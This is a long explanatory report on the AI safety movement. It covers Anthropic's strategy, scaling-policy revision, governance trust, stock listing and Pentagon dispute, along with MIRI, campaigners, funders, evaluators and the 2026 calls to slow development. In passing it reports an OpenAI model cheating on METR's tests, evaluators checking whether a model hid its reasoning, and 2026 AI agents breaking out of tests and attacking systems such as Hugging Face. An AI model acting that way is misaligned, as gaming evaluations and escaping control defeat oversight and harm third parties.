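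The race to the top works best where customers benefit from the safety themselves. A bank will pay more for a coding assistant that does not leak its passwords or delete its files, so competitors have to improve theirs. But the bank has no reason to pay extra for a slightly smaller chance that AI kills everyone, since it gets that benefit whichever assistant it buys. For that kind of safety, a careful company has to rely on embarrassing its rivals, attracting researchers who care, or giving governments a standard to copy into law. Amodei described this pressure in an interview, saying that if most of the industry behaves well, the companies that would not do so on their own have little choice but to follow.

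### Claude in 2022 and the early assurances

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, at least half a year before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it at the time. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had decided to use Claude for safety research first, and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It also wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

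Anthropic's decision to stay out of the chatbot market in 2022 is the best evidence that its founders meant what they said. Having the first good chatbot on the market turned out to be worth a fortune, and 2022 was the easiest time to get there first. The founders could not have known how large the fortune would be, so the sacrifice looks a little greater now than it did to them. It also delayed the race very little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and after that Anthropic could no longer slow the race by staying out of it.

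Many early supporters understood that the restraint would continue. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the AI safety movement argues in public, includes a summary of the complaint, which alleges that Anthropic's leaders more than once gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most of the usual tests. According to the complaint, the company never clearly acknowledged that its policy had changed.

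The dispute is difficult to settle because so much of it concerns private conversations. *Core Views* described what the company wished and what it generally did, but did not promise that it would stay behind, so Anthropic can fairly say that it broke no written commitment. But the critics mostly accuse it of letting people believe something that was useful for raising money and hiring, and careful wording in a public document does not answer that accusation.

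The presentation to investors strengthens their case. It described a future model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, and TechCrunch reported on it only a month after Anthropic had said it did not want to speed up progress. Anthropic may not have planned to overtake everyone, since its competitors were improving too and it would have needed a much better model by the end of 2024 just to keep up. Even so, the presentation and the earlier statement would have given an investor quite different impressions of the company.

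### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

Some critics in the movement think the trouble began before Anthropic existed. One has called its early researchers "moderate accelerationists", people who hastened AI while saying, and perhaps believing, that they were making it safer.

Much of the charge concerns what the group did at OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei worked with Christiano on training AI from people's judgements, a method that later helped turn language models into usable products. In January 2020 four of Anthropic's seven future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. The paper gave any company with enough money reason to expect bigger models to be better. Amodei then wanted to use all 10,000 processors in Microsoft's new supercomputer for GPT-3, at a time when people considered a model large if it trained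 on a few dozen. Hao reports that some colleagues argued for growing more gradually, but that Amodei was adamant.

The group and its allies have given three answers:

- **Someone else would have done it soon.** The critics reply that nobody else was close to doing it. Google invented the underlying technique, but its managers turned down a proposal to pool their computers for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them.
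- **A lead would give them time to make the models safe.** Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible and then hold back the results. Altman instead sold access to GPT-3 within months of its training, and Amodei apparently felt misled.
- **Waiting would have made progress more sudden.** If nobody trained large models for five years while chips kept improving, the first company to try might leap far ahead in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from. Christiano thinks in hindsight that this effect was real and large. The critics reply that training large models made Nvidia produce more chips, so the leap was still there to be made.

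The second answer has fared worst. Amodei's plan needed the person in charge of releases to agree with him. Anthropic solved that problem by putting him in charge, but it could not control the other companies, which were now free to release models as good as his.

The critics' argument that *less reckless is still reckless* is weaker, because the founders have always agreed that their work is dangerous. They claim that the alternative is worse, and a critic has to show that it is not.

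### The scaling policy and its revision

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its most important governance commitment. The policy sorted models into levels by how much damage they could do and specified the safeguards each level required. For example, if tests showed that a new model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic could not release it until it had blocked that kind of help and protected the model from theft. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause until they were.

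Christiano, then one of the trustees overseeing Anthropic, argued that such policies reduced risk because they made the need for protection urgent and a pause more likely. He also said they were no substitute for regulation, and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Others in the movement disliked the policy from the start. Oliver Habryka objected that its name implied a company could scale responsibly, which was the point in dispute. Siméon Campos thought the format let companies promise more than they delivered.

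For a while the policy seemed to be producing a race to the top. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic was probably not the only cause, because the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic also applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under the policy, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

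Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's central promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models in place of the old conditions.

Anthropic reasoned that if one company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful of them would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The same argument justified founding the company, and it may be correct. But Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway. Either the promise was a mistake, or Anthropic was betting that competitors and governments would make similar promises, and they didn't. The second explanation is kinder to Anthropic, but it counts against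 the company's theory that its presence at the frontier would raise the industry's standards.

Under the new condition, the pledge also no longer applies in the cases where it mattered. A company with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still be ahead. Companies are tempted to skip safeguards when a rival is six weeks behind, and Anthropic has now said that it may keep going in that situation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the same position in the company's prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does, as Amodei proposed in an essay that September.

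### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's other main safeguard concerns who appoints its directors. The company has always been a public benefit corporation, but shareholders normally choose such a company's directors, and only shareholders can sue them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as the company's main innovation.

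The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves for a year at a time. They hold a special class of share that entitles them to elect and remove some of the directors, and the number rose in stages until it was a majority. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), added a layer of control for the founders. With the listing, power is divided like this:

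| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders | Cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | Cast the remaining votes, one per share |
| Employees' special shares | Vote on a few matters only |
| Strategic partners | Generally have no vote |

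The founders' 50.1 per cent comes from a single Anthropic share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote in that company, so any four can decide how to use the share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the share will disappear once most of the founders have gone. The directors will then fall into three groups of similar size, which serve three-year terms and come up for re-election at different times, making a hostile takeover harder.

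The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect directors who will. It also cannot directly halt a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them. Anthropic designed the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences, and has said it does not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business.

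Shareholders can also take away the trust's powers, an arrangement Anthropic described in 2023 as a "failsafe". A large enough supermajority can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the size required rose as the trust gained power. The company defended the arrangement as an experiment, of a kind that few people get right the first time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but points out the same shareholder power.

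Since the listing, the main threat to the trust has come from the founders rather than outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If the trust's four directors wanted to hold back a model for a year and dismissed Amodei for refusing, the founders and staff could use their votes to reverse the decision. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to reverse a similar decision in 2023. This arrangement is fine if the founders are the most careful people at the company, and the prospectus does call them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but the trust cannot protect anyone from the founders if it needs their agreement to work.

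The people involved are mostly experienced managers and officials, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees came from a defence think tank, two global health charities and a group of charities associated with effective altruism. Christiano, the only one who did research on AI alignment, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026. When a later trustee with a background in law and international affairs joined, Anthropic quoted the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, on the importance of geopolitical competition. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. People like these may be better than AI researchers at standing up to a chief executive, and the head of a drug company has experience of holding back a product to test it. But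 they would still depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them that a model was dangerous.

### Revenue and the stock market listing

Anthropic's growth is usually measured by its run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is higher than the past year's actual revenue, and it would badly overstate future revenue if customers left. The figures for the end of 2025 and April 2026 come from a company statement reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. Those for February and March come from people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Small's *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (2026). The latest figure is the most reliable because it comes from a filing with the US financial regulator, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of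 Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Asianet Newsable |
| February 2026 | about $14 billion | Small |
| Early March 2026 | over $19 billion | Small |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | Asianet Newsable |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a tool that writes software. In late 2025, the company told investors it would break even in 2028, according to Fortune. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its filing, the company warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

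The third step of the company's case, that selling models would pay for frontier research, has come true on a larger scale than its founders could have expected. But Anthropic has also agreed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing, and to do that it will probably have to keep releasing better models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI (the process behind Good's intelligence explosion), and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

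On 19 November Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price. The company and some existing shareholders had sold $81.3 billion worth of shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth from the company.

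On the day of the listing, Amodei made a pledge that sounds stronger than the scaling policy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic will pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not mention competitors. He also said that the money made it easier to resist business pressure, and in the short run he is right. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and gained about $79 billion from the listing, while a little under $70 billion of its commitments falls due within a year. It could afford a pause of several months, which would be much harder for OpenAI. A long pause would be harder to afford, and Amodei's pledge does not bind anyone as the old policy was supposed to.

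### The dispute with the Defense Department

Field theory leads one to expect an incumbent to have allies in government, but Anthropic's worst crisis so far came from the government itself.

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. The department answered that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, three days after the new scaling policy took effect, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial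 ties with Anthropic.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk under two different laws, winning one case and losing the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims and that Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". A month later, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in that case depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that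 a company which builds restrictions into its model might add more. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can still use it.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money and official favour for a principle. It is less useful as evidence of how the company would act on catastrophic risk, because the two limits concerned what people do with Claude, and the company had just loosened its promise about losing control of AI altogether. The quarrel may also have been good publicity, but nobody could have counted on that in February, when the government was telling every defence contractor in the country to stop dealing with the company.

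The designation is also fair evidence that Anthropic lacks the state support an incumbent would expect. The trouble had been building. Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes a year of public quarrels in 2025, when Amodei campaigned against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and for limits on selling chips to China. But the government still treated Anthropic as a company it needed. Days before calling it a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that officials kept discussing the use of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, for sensitive work while they defended the designation.

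The attack had little visible effect on Anthropic's sales. When the dispute began, the entire Pentagon contract was worth about 1 per cent of the company's annual run rate, which more than quadrupled between March and October. Hundreds of large businesses were each paying Anthropic more than a million dollars a year, so it could refuse the department's terms, which a company dependent on defence contracts would have had to accept.

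## Safety groups that stayed outside the companies

Many people who feared advanced AI never joined a company that builds it. Some campaign for a halt, some test the companies' models, and others fund both kinds of work. These groups look like the remaining challengers in the field theory sense, since they have little power over the industry but a clear idea of how it should change. However, many of them depend on the companies or their investors for money, staff or information.

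### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on research. Its staff treated safety as a mathematical problem, asking, for example, how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, says that safety researchers still use ideas from this period, such as "corrigibility", meaning that a machine accepts correction. According to the same paper, MIRI also helped the industry more directly when Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor.

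In 2023 MIRI became more pessimistic about whether researchers would learn to control smarter-than-human AI before somebody built it. After ChatGPT got policymakers talking about extinction, MIRI also became more hopeful that governments might step in. In a strategy update, it said research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put public communication and policy change ahead of research.

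MIRI thinks governments could stop everyone from building AGI, which contradicts the AI company founders' first premise, that someone will build it whatever anyone else does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out how. The draft agreement would ban dangerous AI research by law and use several kinds of check to catch countries that cheat. Scher and colleagues think it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, though further advances in AI could weaken it. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and this agrees with what Altman told Musk in 2015. They disagree with him about whether politics can change, and it is less likely to change if everyone who is worried about AI assumes that it can't.

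MIRI has tried to change the politics of AI mainly through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025. MIRI (2025) reports that members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but admits it does not know how much action will follow. MIRI was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to present the book as a success.

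One reader of the strategy update predicted that MIRI would fail to win political influence and would only put people off technical research. The effect on research doesn't seem to have happened so far. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. The prediction about political influence is harder to dismiss, because MIRI has far less money than Anthropic. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in all of 2025, which is less than Anthropic took in every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

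### Letters and protests

The Future of Life Institute has run the movement's best-known campaigns. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and others, and Musk gave it $10 million the following year. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it. So did Musk, about two weeks after registering xAI, which could have used the pause to catch up. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused its training.

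Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had not signed the March letter, but they signed this statement. Campos and Schiff attribute much of the news coverage to the chief executives' signatures. Signing required no action, and a chief executive could believe the whole statement and still conclude that his own careful company must stay ahead.

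In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The companies could have resumed the race after a six-month pause, but this ban might never end. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. None of the three chief executives signed, and few of the signatories worked for the laboratories. Laboratory employees wrote their own letter in 2026.

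Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. It therefore does not need money from anyone in the AI business and is free to offend the companies.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests to make similar demands, with far less money. Holly Elmore, who founded its US branch, spoke in 2026 at a protest called Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises such protests for making hedged demands. It argues that the movement warned people before it had built a coalition broad enough to turn their fear into political action. The article followed a violent attack, which it attributes to the same writings about doom that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

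Campos and Schiff also think the movement is too small and too full of experts, and compare it with the work of the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira. Spira threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations. He also talked regularly to their employees about the changes he wanted, and could offer to call off the campaign in return for them. The AI safety movement has plenty of people who can talk to the companies, but its protests have been too small to give them much to bargain with.

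### The 2017 grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the movement's main funder. It gives away money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations and careers do the most good. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to reduce the risks of AI, according to Campos and Schiff. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) argues that such donors not only pay for research that experts propose but also try to reshape whole fields and change who counts as an expert.

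Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant was the $30 million over three years that it promised OpenAI in March 2017. The sum was roughly a fifth of all the donations OpenAI says it received. Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation.

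Critics in the movement say that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened AI. Campos and Schiff describe the reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant hardly changed the pace of AI, and that it may have given the foundation a say in how OpenAI handled safety. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, the foundation could not have gained much by threatening to withhold it. The defence is stronger if OpenAI also wanted the foundation's advice and good name.

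Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, when his wife and brother-in-law were starting Anthropic. He may have won concessions in private, but his presence did not stop OpenAI from turning to Microsoft for money or selling access to its models. The foundation's network probably mattered more in 2023, when four directors dismissed Altman. One of them was Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy and had joined the board in 2021. That influence lasted only until OpenAI's staff and Microsoft sided with Altman.

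### Investors who also pay the critics

Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies mainly to have a voice on safety inside them. His small stake in DeepMind gave him a reason to talk to its founders but far too few votes to overrule anyone. In 2023, two years after he invested in Anthropic, he praised its attention to safety but said he was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work. That year he also signed the letter asking for a pause, but his investment did not give him the power to make Anthropic pause.

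The same investors also support the companies' fiercest critics. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives these figures for the fundraiser and the two gifts that followed it:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million |
| About 350 individual donors | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million |

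Tallinn is the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. About 70 per cent of the total therefore came from two early investors in Anthropic, although MIRI wants governments to stop what Anthropic is doing. This is good evidence that AI investors will fund opposition to AI. Relying on them is also a weakness for MIRI, because the 350 individual donors would have covered less than a quarter of the roughly $8 million it planned to spend in 2026.

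Campos and Schiff warn about relying on a few rich donors, and give the example of Bankman-Fried. Groups that had counted on his grants lost them almost overnight when FTX collapsed.

Anthropic's founders and staff could soon become the movement's largest donors. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and the company offered to add up to three shares for each one that early employees pledged to charity. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field. A 1 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $20 billion at the $2 trillion valuation it reached in November 2026, around sixty times what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety by 2023.

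A donor who keeps Anthropic shares will lose money if the company has to stop for a long time, and may hesitate to fund a group that wants it to. Selling the shares before giving the money away removes this financial interest.

### Evaluators and their access

Evaluators test whether a model could cause serious harm. They need early access to the model, which only the company that made it can give them. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It does not take payment from companies for its evaluations, but it has relied on them for free computing and access to unreleased models.

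The company decides what the testers see and for how long. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025. Later that year, OpenAI also let METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning, which made it easier to tell whether the model was hiding anything. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it came out.

METR has still published findings that a company would prefer to leave out, including that o3 sometimes cheated on METR's tests. But a company can influence an evaluator without censoring it, because every evaluator knows that the company can give its next model to a friendlier one.

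The people who do this work often know one another well. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, according to Transformer, and METR has hired others from Coefficient Giving and similar organisations. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups and researchers working on advanced AI.

People move in the other direction too. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, sat on Anthropic's board while he worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Christiano has held posts at OpenAI and Anthropic and has also been a US government safety official. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, but Transformer concludes that the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

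### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this community holds together. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, lists the four activities they examined:

- building a community through web forums and career advice
- forecasting when advanced AI will arrive
- doing safety research
- running prize competitions.

The researchers start with an imagined student who joins a reading group, learns about AI risk on online forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. They conclude that people like her belong to a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach all three.

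On this account, the line between insiders and outsiders matters less than it seems, because the student could move from the company to an evaluator without changing her friends, reading or view of the problem. But MIRI and Anthropic come from the same community and still want opposite things done about frontier models.

The risk is greater for questions that nobody in the community thinks to ask. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed that interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. If he is right, Anthropic has helped set the research agenda of people who do not work there.

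Outside checks on the research seem rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This was a small pilot that he coded alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations.

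### Staying close or staying away

Campos and Schiff ask readers to imagine environmental activists and oil executives who are close friends. They think such ties could discourage the movement's main organisations from paying for anything too hostile to the companies. Defenders of these ties answer that a few companies make almost all the important decisions about AI, so people who keep their distance won't hear about those decisions in time or be able to affect them.

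The defenders have a stronger case about information than about influence. METR learned things about GPT-5 that it could not have learned from the public version. It is much harder to name a model that a company held back, or a deal it turned down, because a donor or small investor asked it to. Because this kind of influence is mostly private, people can easily miss it or exaggerate it.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme was doing good or helping to speed up AI. Other groups work without access to the laboratories or money from the companies. PauseAI protests outside the companies' offices, and members of Stop AI, a smaller group, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. These groups only want the companies to stop, so the companies cannot punish them by withdrawing a favour.

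MIRI's campaigners do not need early access to models either, because their argument does not depend on what any one model can do. They still use new models to illustrate it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) recommends a Fox News segment in which MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, connected the wider dangers of advanced AI to Anthropic's Mythos, a model about which most public information came from Anthropic.

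## Company staff and chiefs ask for slower development, 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, broke out of tests at several companies and attacked systems that nobody had asked them to touch. In July, more than a thousand employees of the frontier laboratories asked the US government to help prepare ways of controlling the pace of AI development. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that development should slow down. Both requests fell far short of the halt that outside campaigners had sought for years, and both left most of the work to governments.

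### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,324 signatories by early August, when Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever were among them. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as signatories.

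Signing the letter took little courage because so many senior people had signed it. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. The letter is therefore weak evidence of a split between staff and managers. It is better evidence for Mowshowitz's point, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that many people in these companies expect AI to speed up AI research soon and are frightened of what follows.

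The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop them. Two countries that agreed to limit the training of new models, for example, would need some way to check each other's data centres. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

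The signatories thought that no company or country could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem: every laboratory might prefer a general slowdown, but one that slows down alone falls behind. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The argument that no company can slow down alone may well be right, but companies can also use it as an excuse not to go first.

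The US government had already delayed both leading companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Fortune suggests this explains the letter's careful, slightly vague wording. The government's measures restricted who could use a finished model, while the signatories worried about what the companies do with a model before anyone outside sees it.

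### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Company researchers were already worried about this a year earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and the rest of the industry. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

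Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research by themselves, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, since even experts struggle to recognise those in advance. The company researchers all said their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. Another student said that bringing up the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

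Some company researchers attributed the difference to having watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. Other participants said that people who already believe in fast progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies also have investors to impress. If so, the 1,324 signatures on the letter are not all independent judgements.

The study is small and its sample is not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, and those who agreed may care more about the subject than those who did not. The team found ten of the 25 through professional contacts, including people from a training programme for safety researchers, or through other participants' recommendations. The lead author alone devised the categories, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort some of the participants' positions into them. With seven people on one side and nine on the other,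 two or three different interviewees could have changed the result. Academics may also have changed their minds since the interviews, as models have improved a great deal.

### The pauses

Both leading companies stopped some work in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

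In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a much wider pause that covered training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The end date of OpenAI's September pause is less clear. In mid-November the company hired evaluators to study its largest reinforcement learning run, among other things, so training on that scale had probably restarted or was about to. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site drawing on CNBC, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release advanced models that autumn and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it.

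On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. No accident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by waiting that long.

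This delay is better evidence of restraint than the earlier pauses, because any company whose product has just attacked strangers has good reason to switch it off for a while, even if only for legal reasons. But the public has only Anthropic's word for when pretraining would otherwise have started. The company had also released two new frontier models that month, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the delay did not leave customers waiting for a new model.

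### Amodei's essay and the replies

The best-known call for slower development came on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

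1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second step requires cooperation from its rivals. It also requires help from governments, because Amodei thought some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult. For example, competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less.

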